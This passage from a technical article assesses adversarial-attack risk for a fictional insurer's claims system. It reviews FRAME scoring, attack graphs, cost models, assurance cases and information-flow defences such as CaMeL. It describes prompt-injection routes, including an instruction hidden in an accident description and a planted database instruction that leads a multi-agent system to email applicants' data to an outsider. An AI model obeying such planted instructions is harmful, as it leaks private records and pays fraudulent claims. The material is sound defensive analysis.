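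Differential privacy and certified radii come closest to each other in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024). The method examines several noisy versions of an image, and each step can depend on the results of earlier ones. To certify the final label, Lyu and colleagues use a composition theorem from differential privacy. If step $i$ adds noise of size $\sigma_i$, the steps together have the same certificate as a single step with noise $\sigma$, where

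$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Two steps with noise of 1 therefore count as one step with noise of about 0.71. For the same share of votes, the radius is 29% smaller, but the second step can focus on the relevant part of the image, making the vote more decisive. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 points over ordinary smoothing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the approach to a long series of steps that gradually remove noise from an image.

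In this method, however, the two "neighbouring datasets" are two versions of one image, so the guarantee limits the effect of small pixel changes on the output and does not protect the people in the training data. An assessor cannot add a privacy parameter of 1.5 for customer records to a certified radius of 0.25 for a photograph, even though both may rest on similar mathematics.

Neither figure limits the other. Suppose a classifier rates damage as severe whenever the first pixel is brighter than a fixed value. It reveals nothing about any customer because it never used customer data, but a tiny change to that pixel can reverse its answer. Another classifier might label every photograph "severe" if a certain customer's record was in the training data and "minor" if it wasn't. Its certified radius is unlimited because no change to a photograph can alter its answer, yet a single query reveals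 whether that customer's record was used.

An attacker can bypass both guarantees through the surrounding software and staff. With a claims handler's stolen password, an attacker can approve a payment without fooling the classifier. If a fault in the claims website lets visitors open other customers' files by changing a number in the address, the two published statistics still have a total privacy loss of 1.5, but anybody can read the records behind them. The theorem about further processing doesn't help, because it requires that later steps never touch the raw data, and the faulty website reads that data directly.

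## Frameworks that turn attack data into risk scores

No theorem covers the insurer's whole claims application, including its classifier, website and staff. The insurer could still estimate risk by combining published attack success rates with its knowledge of the system and expert opinion. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a largely automated way to do this. The method scores nearly 80 kinds of attack from 0 to 10 and ranks them for the system's owner.

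### One attack, step by step

FRAME starts with a questionnaire about one system and one attacker, such as a customer or an employee. The system's owner needs to know the system but not adversarial machine learning, and a language model rewords the questions to fit the system. Eighteen questions cover conditions that affect an attacker's chances, such as how easy it is to alter the training data. Eleven cover the severity of different harms, and four are about the model and its data. FRAME converts the answers about conditions and harms into numbers between 0 and 1.

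A fixed table links each attack to the harms it causes and the conditions it depends on, called feasibility factors. Suppose a fraud ring attacks the insurer's damage-photo classifier by trial and error, altering photographs and watching which claims get paid. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

FRAME first multiplies the feasibility factors. The classifier reads raw pixels rather than hand-designed features, which scores 1. The insurer runs basic checks on incoming photographs, which scores 0.5. The ring sees only whether a claim is paid, which scores 0.4. The product is 0.2. FRAME then multiplies this product by the ease of a digital attack and, separately, by the ease of a physical one. Uploading an edited photograph is very easy (1) and staging damage is harder (0.5), so feasibility is 0.2 for the digital attack and 0.1 for the physical one.

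The next step takes the logarithm of each feasibility $F(a)$ and rescales it:

$$N(a)=\frac{\log(F(a)+\epsilon)-\min}{\max-\min}$$

Here min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among the listed attacks in the same mode, digital or physical, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If the listed feasibilities run from 0.0004 to 0.4 in digital mode and from 0.0002 to 0.2 in physical mode, the rescaled feasibility of this attack is 0.90 in both modes.

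FRAME takes the success rates from a database of published attacks. If no record matches the attack and the system exactly, it relaxes the criteria step by step and gives looser matches less weight. For example, if the closest records average 70%, looser ones average 40%, and the closest count double, the digital success rate is 60%. We assume a physical success rate of 30%. FRAME doesn't use the insurer's own test result of 20%, although the insurer could substitute it.

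Multiplying feasibility by success rate gives 0.54 for the digital attack and 0.27 for the physical one. FRAME combines them as if they were independent:

$$1-(1-0.54)(1-0.27)\approx0.66$$

The last input is impact. The printed formula multiplies $(1-\text{severity})$ over all the harms that an attack causes, so the result falls as severity rises, and a harm with the highest severity, 1, would give a risk of zero. The accompanying text describes an impact that rises with severity. The calculation here therefore uses

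$$I(a)=1-\prod_i(1-\text{severity}_i),$$

which fits the published scores better. The same trial-and-error attack scores 7.48 on two of the systems that Shapira and colleagues assessed and 5.984 on two others, which is exactly 0.8 times as much. That is what one would expect if the systems differed only in severity, at 1 and 0.8.

This attack causes one harm, a wrong output for an input the attacker chooses. If the insurer rates its severity at 0.8, the final score is $10\times0.66\times0.8$, or about 5.3. The formula as printed would give 1.3.

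### Scores that depend on the attack list

The rescaling makes an attack's score depend on which other attacks are on the list. Suppose two attacks would do the same harm. Trial and error has a log-feasibility of −0.2 and works 45% of the time. Preparing photographs on a stolen copy of the classifier is harder, with a log-feasibility of −1, but works 90% of the time. The most feasible attack on the list has a log-feasibility of 0.

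| Lowest log-feasibility on the list | Likelihood, trial and error | Likelihood, stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.375 | 0.150 |
| −2 | 0.405 | 0.450 |

Trial and error ranks first in the top row and second in the bottom row. Adding a single entry to the list, such as a very difficult poisoning attack with a log-feasibility of −2, causes this change. The order changes once the minimum log-feasibility drops below −1.8. Without the logarithm and the rescaling, the likelihoods would be about 0.28 and 0.09 (if the logarithms are base 10), whatever else was on the list.

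An attack that FRAME rules out may have the same effect. FRAME sets some attacks' scores to zero, such as those that need full knowledge of a model when the attacker has only partial knowledge. But this step comes last in the published rules, so such an attack could still set the bottom of the scale. If any attack has a feasibility of exactly zero, the bottom of the scale is the logarithm of $\epsilon$, a constant chosen for numerical convenience. If the highest feasibility is 1, an attack with feasibility 0.01 gets a rescaled value of 0.67 when $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$ and 0.35 when it is $10^{-3}$.

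Rescaling also removes anything that all the attacks have in common. Halving every feasibility shifts every logarithm by the same amount and leaves the rescaled values unchanged, as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible. This is why staging damage and uploading a photograph both came out at 0.90, even though one was half as easy as the other. The design of the model's input features is a factor for every attack on FRAME's list, so an insurer that made all attacks harder by redesigning those features might see no improvement in its scores. Scores from different systems are also hard to compare, because the most feasible attack on each gets a 1 even if one system is much better protected.

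Multiplying more factors also lowers the score. Four factors that each score 0.8 multiply to 0.41, and ten multiply to 0.11. Trial-and-error evasion depends on four factors in each mode and some backdoor attacks on about ten, so those backdoor attacks score much lower when the individual factors are similar. Some of that difference is reasonable, because an attack with many prerequisites is usually harder. But splitting one question into two similar ones would also lower the score, even though the attack would be no harder.

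### Success rates from published papers

Shapira and colleagues built their database by using ChatGPT-4o to extract attack records from papers published since 2010 in selected journals and conferences. They checked 50 records by hand and gave each an accuracy score. The average was 0.8, which could mean that every record was mostly right or that a fifth were useless. The second would be worse for a ranking. If the checkers had simply marked records right or wrong, a result of 80% from 50 records would be consistent with a true share of correct records in the database between about 67% and 89%.

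Even accurately copied success rates may not apply to the insurer. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, while attacks meant to slow down or disable a system account for 4% of the records. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work. The sign-hiding attacks that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on commercial cars succeeded about an eighth as often as in the original papers. If the rates in the database were inflated by that much, the insurer's likelihood estimate would be several times too high.

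### Six applications and three experts

The validation covered six systems that organisations use: a scorer of customer reviews, an email malware classifier, a program that steers mobile-network traffic, a ranker of product images, a controller for satellite beams and a classifier of product relevance. Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire. They then agreed in all six cases that the attacks FRAME had ranked highest were the most serious, although for the image ranker they endorsed only the top three attacks.

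Three experts in adversarial machine learning also discussed each system and completed one questionnaire together. They rated FRAME's overall accuracy at 8 to 10 out of 10, with an average of 9. They rated the individual attacks in the top five at an average of 9.2 for score accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

These scores are high, but the experts had seen FRAME's output before they judged it, which makes it easier to agree with. They also answered jointly, so we can't tell how much they would have agreed with each other if they had answered separately. The developers judged a ranking based partly on their own answers about which harms mattered most.

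The evaluation also didn't compare FRAME with any other ranking. FRAME ranked trial-and-error evasion first in five of the six systems, so a rule that always put it first would have matched FRAME's top choice in those five without a questionnaire. A stronger test would compare FRAME's rankings with a simple rule like this one and with rankings that experts made before seeing any scores.

Agreement with experts gives some support to the ranking but almost none to the probabilities. Suppose FRAME gives three attacks likelihoods of 0.66, 0.40 and 0.10, and the true figures are a hundred times smaller. The ranking would still be correct, but the insurer's expected loss would be a hundred times lower than FRAME's figures imply. Testing a probability requires counting events. If attacks with a stated yearly probability of 5% occur in about five of every hundred systems each year, the figure is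 well calibrated. FRAME doesn't state a period or number of attempts for its likelihood, so even good incident data couldn't confirm or refute it yet.

The experts recommended adding a question to FRAME about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring can catch an attacker who makes many. The insurer would want this question, since a fraud ring that learns by trial and error has to file a claim for each attempt.

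### Defences and several models

Shapira and colleagues also update a score after adversarial training by multiplying it by the attack's success rate against adversarially trained models. For the review scorer, a rate of 30% lowers the top score from 5.984 to 1.795. But the old score already includes a success rate, so this method counts success twice. If an attack worked 60% of the time both before and after the training, the score would fall by 40% even though the defence had no effect. Replacing the old rate with the new one would avoid this problem.

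The update leaves the privacy scores unchanged. Song and colleagues found that adversarial training can make membership inference much easier, so some of those scores should probably rise.

For an application with several models, Shapira and colleagues propose assessing each one separately and merging the results into one list. The insurer would get the same list whether a fraudster had to fool both checks or could succeed by fooling either one. The list would also mix scores that FRAME had rescaled separately for each model.

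### Expert comparisons and attack graphs

Bitton and colleagues proposed a framework for analyzing threats to the whole system, which accounts for what an attacker must do first. It consists of a severity score for each kind of attack and a map of the routes an attacker could take through the system.

They based the severity score on the opinions of eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning. The experts compared attributes of attacks two at a time. For example, they judged whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain data similar to the training data or to manipulate what a sensor records, and by how much. The analytic hierarchy process turns such comparisons into weights and checks whether the comparisons are consistent. An expert who considers A three times as important as B, and B twice as important as C, should consider A six times as important as C.

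Bitton and colleagues asked experts to revise their answers if they were too inconsistent, so the final consistency of all eight isn't evidence that they were right. The agreement between experts is more informative. It was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.71 between two experts. This agreement is strong, but nobody has compared the experts' opinions with incidents.

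The experts gave the most weight to the access and knowledge an attacker needs and less to the attack's success rate, so a large improvement in robustness would change the severity score only modestly. Evasion by trial and error, evasion with a substitute model trained on similar data, and model extraction received the highest severity scores. Poisoning scored low because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

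FRAME's rankings are similar, but this is weak confirmation. Shabtai co-wrote both papers, and both methods favour attacks with few prerequisites.

The second part is an attack graph, which maps the steps an attacker can take through a system. Some points on the map are facts, such as "the attacker can change the training data". Others are steps, and a step is possible only if all its preconditions hold. Several routes may lead to the same fact, and an attacker needs only one of them. MulVAL, an open-source tool, generates such graphs from network scans and lists of known software flaws. Bitton and colleagues added rules for machine-learning components, for instance that an attacker who can change a model's training data can poison the model when it is retrained.

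They demonstrated it on a small invented company network with two routes to evading a model. On the direct route, the attacker queries the company's online prediction service and refines an input until the model gets it wrong. On the poisoning route, the attacker takes over the web server, uses a database flaw to change the training data, and waits for the next retraining. The risk of a route is the product of its probabilities, multiplied by the impact:

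| Route | Probability | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evasion | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Poisoning | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Poisoning has twice the impact but half the risk, so the company should deal with direct evasion first.

This order is fragile because the printed equation reverses the scale used in the worked example. The example sensibly gives an attack with medium performance a higher probability (about 0.61) than one with low performance (0.35). The equation assigns 0.35 to high performance and 0.71 to low. Anyone who applied it as printed would get risks of 0.201 for direct evasion and 0.203 for poisoning, and would address poisoning first.

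The probabilities are a bigger problem. Bitton and colleagues took 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 from version 2 of CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, where they are weights for how complicated a flaw is to exploit. The values are not based on how often attackers succeed. Bitton and colleagues also replace any measured robustness score with one of three values, so a change in an attack's success rate matters only if it moves the attack into another category. The impact figures are rough as well. The experts judged tampering more severe than denial of service, but the worked example gives both 0.33.

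The structure of the graph is more useful than its numbers. If the company repairs the database flaw, the poisoning route disappears, however vulnerable the model is to poisoned data. An attack graph also distinguishes the two versions of the claims application. In the strict version, an attacker must fool both checks to get paid, while in the lenient version fooling either one is enough. However, the framework assumes that failures are independent when it calculates the probability of payment.

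### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, approach risk as an investment decision. Their model compares the cost of errors with and without a robust model. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy a robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks as often as on everything else. Setting the two expected costs equal gives

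$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}.$$

(The general equation in the paper lacks one $z$, but its special case for equal costs, $z=pA$, is correct.) A robust model that loses less accuracy than this is worth having, before the cost of training it. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the result depends heavily on the cost of an attack:

| Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error | Lowest acceptable accuracy of the robust model |
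|---|---|
| The same | 94.05% |
| 10 times | 86.3% |
| 100 times | 47.3% |

Raff and colleagues calculate only the first row. They conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models, but acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example if a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't return it. The other rows show how much this difference matters. An insurer that loses 100 times as much to a fraudster as to an ordinary mistake could accept a robust model that is wrong more than half the time if it had no better option.

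The insurer could also replace the assumption that every attack succeeds with its own measurements. If attacks succeed 20% of the time against the ordinary classifier and 8% against the robust one, the acceptable loss of accuracy on honest claims is

$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,(0.20-0.08)}{c_n(1-p)}.$$

If 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, this is only 0.12 percentage points. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, it is 1.2 points. The robustness scores do contribute to a financial decision here, but only their difference matters, and the insurer has to multiply it by the attack rate and the relative cost of an attack, which robustness tests don't measure.

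Raff and colleagues discuss the attacker's finances only qualitatively. They argue, for example, that few people would copy a commercial translation service from its replies, because covering all pairs of its more than 100 languages would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times. That seems right for an attacker who wants to launch a rival service, but it is less convincing for one who wants a single language pair or needs a copy only to prepare evasion attacks.

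Raff and colleagues also sort nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge by how realistic they are. They label evasion by attackers with little or partial knowledge realistic, poisoning by the same attackers unrealistic, and any attack that needs full knowledge impractical. They say the values behind this table are their own judgement. In the version published in 2025, they add that the labels describe an average company and so may not fit a particular one. In one of their cases, the antivirus company Cylance sold its detector to home users, so anybody could take it apart and learn which pieces of text made a malicious file look harmless. They consider robust training one of the few workable defences in that case.

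### Inputs that remain guesses

Each framework adds information that a success rate lacks, but also needs inputs for which there is little or no incident data.

| Framework | What it adds to a success rate | Inputs that remain guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FRAME | The attacker's access, and which harms the owner fears most | How much each condition helps the attacker; severity on a scale without units |
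| Bitton and colleagues | The steps an attacker must complete first | The probability of each step; the size of the impact |
| Raff and colleagues | The cost of errors, and the accuracy a defence gives up | The share of predictions that are attacks; the cost of an attack |

Raff and colleagues looked for documented attacks outside the laboratory and found eight, several of which were demonstrations by researchers. The small number may mean that such attacks are rare, but successful evasion attacks can also go unnoticed. The search also excluded attacks made without algorithms, so it might not have counted the masks and photographs that fraudsters held up to ID.me's cameras. An insurer loses the same amount whether or not the fraudster used an algorithm.

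The insurer could replace some of these guesses with measurements. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies regularly pick predictions at random and have people check them thoroughly, which puts an upper limit on how common attacks can be. If the insurer examined 1,000 random claims and found no attacks, it could say with 95% confidence that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of claims, assuming its investigators can recognise an attack. At that rate, with 95% accuracy and attacks costing the same as ordinary errors, a robust classifier could give up at most 0.3 points of accuracy. If an attack costs ten times as much, the limit is 2.8 points. The insurer can estimate that ratio from its own claims records, at least for the frauds it has caught.

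## What a system-level threat analysis adds

The insurer may have better ways to protect itself against fraud than improving its damage-photo classifier. It can check this with a system-level threat analysis, which starts from the harms the insurer fears and works back to the ways an attacker could cause them. The analysis below uses the strict version of the claims application, which pays a small claim only if both the classifier and the document-forgery checker accept it. All figures for the insurer are fictional.

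A system-level threat analysis can start from a published checklist. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, 2020) splits a generic machine-learning system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and lists 78 risks. McGraw and colleagues put altered inputs first in their top ten, although they suspect that publicity about these attacks crowds out other risks. They also describe ten risks that arise only in the whole system or between components. For instance, a robustness score doesn't show that staff who trust a model too much are less likely to notice an attack on it, or that staff who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

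### Harms, attackers and budgets

The insurer first lists each harm as a countable event, such as a payment for damage that never happened or a stranger seeing a customer's record. Classifier errors aren't on the list, because they cause no loss until the application acts on them.

The next step is to identify the attackers and the resources each has. A driver who exaggerates a scratch has only one policy. A fraud ring can take out hundreds of policies under false names, but it has to pay a first instalment of 50 euros on each, and the insurer investigates anybody who claims twice in a year. A dishonest claims handler doesn't need a policy or a forgery.

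Robustness research rarely supplies these costs. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually count queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry would prefer the third-place team's approach.

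Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that anybody had used an optimised adversarial input in a real attack, though they acknowledge that such attacks may happen without leaving proof. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders normally can't query a network intrusion detector, which makes optimisation harder. This applies less to the insurer, which tells every customer whether it has paid.

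### Data flows and permissions

The insurer then traces what outsiders can put into each component and what that component can do.

| Component | What outsiders control | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claims website | Everything customers upload or type | Store files, display records |
| Damage-photo classifier | Photographs | Accept or reject photographs |
| Document-forgery checker | Invoices | Accept or reject invoices |
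| Language model | Invoices and descriptions of accidents | Read customer records, draft payments |
| Payment software | Nothing directly | Pay drafts of up to 2,000 euros |
| Claims handlers | Emails and phone calls | Change bank details, approve payments |

The insurer has no robustness score for the language model, which is the most worrying entry because it reads text from strangers and has access to private records and payments.

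This table covers only the running application. McGraw and colleagues also count the engineering process and the sources of data as places where attackers can interfere. If the insurer retrains its classifier on claims it has paid, every successful fraud becomes a training example of an honest claim. The insurer should therefore add retraining to its map.

### Routes to a fraudulent payment

With the map, the insurer can list routes to each harm. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) makes the general point that attackers have methods other than altering a model's inputs. The same work also questions how well the usual threat model for neural networks fits deployed systems. For fraudulent payments, the insurer finds four main routes and estimates what each costs it:

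| Route | Attempts per year | Share that succeed | Loss per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged photograph and invoice | 500 | 6% | €1,500 | €45,000 |
| Genuine invoice from a corrupt garage | 100 | 60% | €1,200 | €72,000 |
| Instruction hidden in the accident description | 200 | 5% | €1,900 | €19,000 |
| Stolen account of a claims handler | 2 | 25% | €60,000 | €30,000 |

The robustness scores of 20% and 10% matter only for forged claims. Of the 20% of forgeries that fool the classifier, 30% also fool the checker, so 6% fool both. If the insurer had only the checker's 10%, it could still cap its estimate of the yearly loss from this route at 75,000 euros, as long as the ring's forgeries resemble the testers'.

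The corrupt garage charges for a dent that was there before the accident. The photograph and the invoice are both genuine, so this attack works without fooling either model. On the third route, a customer with a real scratch writes an instruction to the language model in the accident description, which neither check covers. Someone with a handler's stolen account can approve a payment regardless of the models' outputs.

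All four routes cost 166,000 euros a year, and a perfect classifier would reduce this to 121,000. A classifier that accepts half as many forgeries would save 22,500 euros if the ring kept trying. But the ring currently earns 90 euros on average for each 50-euro instalment, and would earn only 45 after the improvement. The insurer would save the full 45,000 euros if the ring gave up, but might save nothing if the ring turned to corrupt garages instead.

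McGraw and colleagues advise strengthening the weakest link when components do different jobs, and defending in layers when their jobs overlap. Both principles apply here. An attacker can choose among the four routes, so the insurer should start with the route that costs it the most. On the forgery route, the attacker has to beat two checks, so a second layer helps.

### Weaknesses around the model

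A fast decision model returns a choice from a list or a probability, which a program can act on directly. The first, Jev, came out in September 2026. In *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 523 applications built on such models and collected 1,359 reported security weaknesses in the software around the models. They sorted these into 17 types with 34 root causes. The table shows some of the types.

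| Weakness | Reports |
|---|---|
| Sending sensitive data where it shouldn't go | 202 |
| Exposing private data in outputs or stored files | 174 |
| Enforcing a security policy incompletely | 172 |
| Failing to check properly who is using a service | 152 |
| Letting an action go ahead when a check fails | 78 |
| Trusting outside content as instructions or evidence | 35 |

Most of these weaknesses don't require anyone to fool the model. In one smart-home application, a user asked to lock the front door. The model chose "turn off" because that option's description included locking. The program then translated "turn off" into unlocking the door. In another, the program received no judgement because the model's provider rejected the request, but it approved deleting a file anyway.

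The insurer should check for the same mistake. If its payment software treats a missing classifier result as acceptance, a fraudster could upload a photograph that crashes the classifier. The classifier's 20% figure would then be irrelevant to the fraudster's chance of success.

These counts are limited as evidence because they cover reported weaknesses rather than attacks, and only 276 of the weaknesses could have a high impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Li and colleagues looked for defects in application code and in the software that runs the models. Developers may not file a report just because somebody can fool the model, so the low count for untrusted content doesn't show that prompt injection is rare.

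### Controls, detection and end-to-end tests

For each route, the insurer also notes which controls already exist, how soon somebody would notice an attack, and how much money it could recover. Suppose one garage is responsible for all 60 corrupt claims the insurer pays each year. If a monthly comparison of repair prices exposes the garage after 20 payments, the loss falls from 72,000 to 24,000 euros. The comparison saves 48,000 euros, slightly more than a perfect classifier would. Holding every payment for two days would also help, because a handler who reports a stolen account could then stop payments the thief has just approved.

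Delay also makes it harder for attackers to learn what a detector responds to. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks on a large scale, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the result is delayed and depends on several layers, a spammer may not know which action triggered it. A score for the deep-learning model alone would leave out most of this protection.

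The insurer's estimates for each route need an end-to-end test, in which testers attack the complete application and count how often money reaches an account they control. The testers should be able to revise a claim after a refusal, as a fraud ring would, and the insurer should leave its fraud monitoring on without warning the staff who respond to alerts.

The number of tests needed depends on the route. Testers need about 540 independent claims to measure a 6% success rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. A handful of tests may be enough to find out what the payment software does when the classifier crashes, because ordinary code usually responds to the same failure in the same way.

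### Limiting what a language model may do

The insurer can't be sure that its language model will resist every hidden instruction, but it can limit the damage if the model follows one. For example, the payment software could allow only one automatic payment per policy per year, with a maximum of 2,000 euros. A ring with 100 policies could then steal at most 200,000 euros a year through automatic payments, even if every attack on the model succeeded. Lowering the maximum to 500 euros would reduce this to 50,000 euros but give human reviewers more work. Both totals assume that the ring can't bypass the payment software or obtain more policies.

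CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this idea to language-model agents. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted documents, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second, quarantined model reads the documents and extracts the values that the program needs, but it can't call any tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, the software that runs the program labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, policies written as ordinary code check the labels and allow or refuse the call.

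In the claims application, the program might read the invoice, extract the amount, run both checks and draft a payment. If the invoice contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the instruction can't add that step to the program, because the planning model never receives the invoice.

Systems with this protection complete fewer tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five language models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They used 112 industrial maintenance tasks to measure the drop in task completion, and a separate benchmark, with 949 attacks per model and set-up, to measure attack success. They also tested their own extension, multi-CaMeL.

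| Set-up | Average attack success | Fall in completed tasks, all five models | Fall in completed tasks, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | about 14 points |

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. If a document shows that the task needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in the program.

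The remaining 0.2% shows how protecting individual agents can fail to protect the whole system. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent fetched the data from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The second included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, so it followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Every agent was running CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask, any system of this type with at least two agents and one untrusted data source has this vulnerability. Multi-CaMeL removes it by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

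CaMeL's score of 0.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the defence, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The proof that data can't enter the instruction channel is better evidence, but it assumes that the software tracks every dependency between values. The current version can miss some that arise through conditions in the program.

CaMeL also leaves an attacker some influence within the planned steps. If the quarantined model reads the repair cost from the invoice, hidden text could make it report 1,900 euros instead of 400. If the program pays when the file is complete and otherwise asks a handler, hidden text could make an incomplete file look complete. The insurer would still need its payment limit and a policy that compares the amount with an independent estimate.

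The policies strongly affect how many harmless tasks agents can still complete. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design that also labels data but hides it from the planning model only when necessary. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared a FIDES policy with one that sets rules for individual actions and their inputs. Under the FIDES policy, agents completed 33.2% of harmless tasks and 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Under the other policy, the figures were 62.5% and 0.9%. An owner who tried only the FIDES policy might wrongly conclude that this kind of security always prevents agents from completing so many tasks.

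### A robustness score in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure, with evidence supporting each claim. Some industries have used safety cases for decades, and the UK requires them for nuclear energy. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026-2 supports the basic concepts of assurance cases.

A robustness score can be evidence in such a case if the insurer states which claim it supports. For example, testers might submit 1,000 forged invoices and find that the checker accepts 100.

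| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The checker will accept at most 12% of the forged invoices it receives next year |
| Evidence | It accepted 100 of 1,000 in the test, which gives an upper limit of about 12% at 95% confidence |
| Assumptions | Next year's forgeries resemble those in the test, and the insurer doesn't change the checker |
| What would defeat the claim | A new forgery tool, a ring that practises on a copy of the checker, or a faulty update |

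To get from this security claim to a limit on payments, the insurer must also show that every small insurance claim passes through the checker and that the software refuses payment when the checker fails. It can get that evidence by reading and testing the payment code. The insurer should also assign somebody to watch for each event that would undermine a security claim, because the 12% figure means little after a new forgery tool appears.

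The argument can also start from a harm and work back to a reliability target for the model. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) begin with a hazard study, in which experts use prompts such as "too much" or "too little" to identify ways the system could go wrong. They then draw fault trees, which show how component failures combine to cause a harm, and use them to work out how reliable each component must be.

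If the insurer will tolerate a yearly loss of 30,000 euros from forged claims, at most 4% of the 500 attempts can succeed. The checker accepts 30% of the forgeries that fool the classifier, so the classifier can accept at most about 13% of them all, and its current 20% is too high. The insurer couldn't have concluded this from the score alone, and it will have to measure the checker's acceptance rate again after improving the classifier.

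### Expected use and attackers

Dong and colleagues also propose a way to turn local robustness tests into one failure rate for a classifier. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the classifier fails in each, and weight the results by how often the cell will occur in use:

$$\lambda=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i .$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate in cell $i$ and $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell. In their simplest example, each input is a point in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average failure rate over the cells is 0.30%, and weighting by expected use raises it to 0.49%.

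The method assumes that inputs arrive independently and that the available data represent real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may fail, because developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each class. For images, there are far too many cells to test them all, so they test a sample.

Weighting cells by expected use is a sensible way to estimate how often honest customers will get a wrong decision, but it can badly understate the danger from an attacker. Suppose 99.9% of honest photographs fall in cells where the classifier fails 0.1% of the time, and the rest fall in cells where it fails 40% of the time. The weighted failure rate is only 0.14%, but a fraudster who knows where the weak cells are will succeed in 40% of random tries there.

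The weighted rate shows how much a blind search would cost. A fraudster who tries photographs at random from the honest distribution needs about 700 on average to find one on which the classifier fails. At 50 euros per policy, the search would cost roughly 36,000 euros, which would deter almost anybody. But a fraudster with a stolen copy of the classifier may be able to run all 700 tries in seconds.

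### What audits, standards and the law ask for

Audit guidance increasingly distinguishes between models and systems. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) derives 43 requirements for audits of AI robustness from 74 publications. When 128 practitioners rated these requirements, about 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, about external components and suppliers. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

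Owotogbe and colleagues explain that a robustness claim should include the subject of the audit, the required behaviour, the test conditions and the pass mark. The subject may be one model or the whole system, but they warn that testing a model may not be enough to draw a conclusion about the system. They add that evidence can become outdated when the data, the model or the deployment changes. By this standard, "the checker stops 90% of forgeries" is incomplete, because it leaves out who made the forgeries and what rate is good enough.

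The insurer can use NIST's 2025 taxonomy to look for gaps in its list of attacks on models, but the taxonomy sets no pass marks and won't reveal the corrupt garage. NIST's separate, voluntary risk-management framework also covers broader qualities such as safety and resilience.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as Owotogbe and colleagues summarise it, requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack, and to remain so in use. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned data, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no numerical threshold, so a robust accuracy of 70% does not by itself establish either compliance or a breach. Providers that breach their obligations risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

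Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months for many of these systems, so companies need to check which date now applies. The insurer may not face these duties at all, because the act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but probably not a motor-claims application.

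### Costs and blind spots

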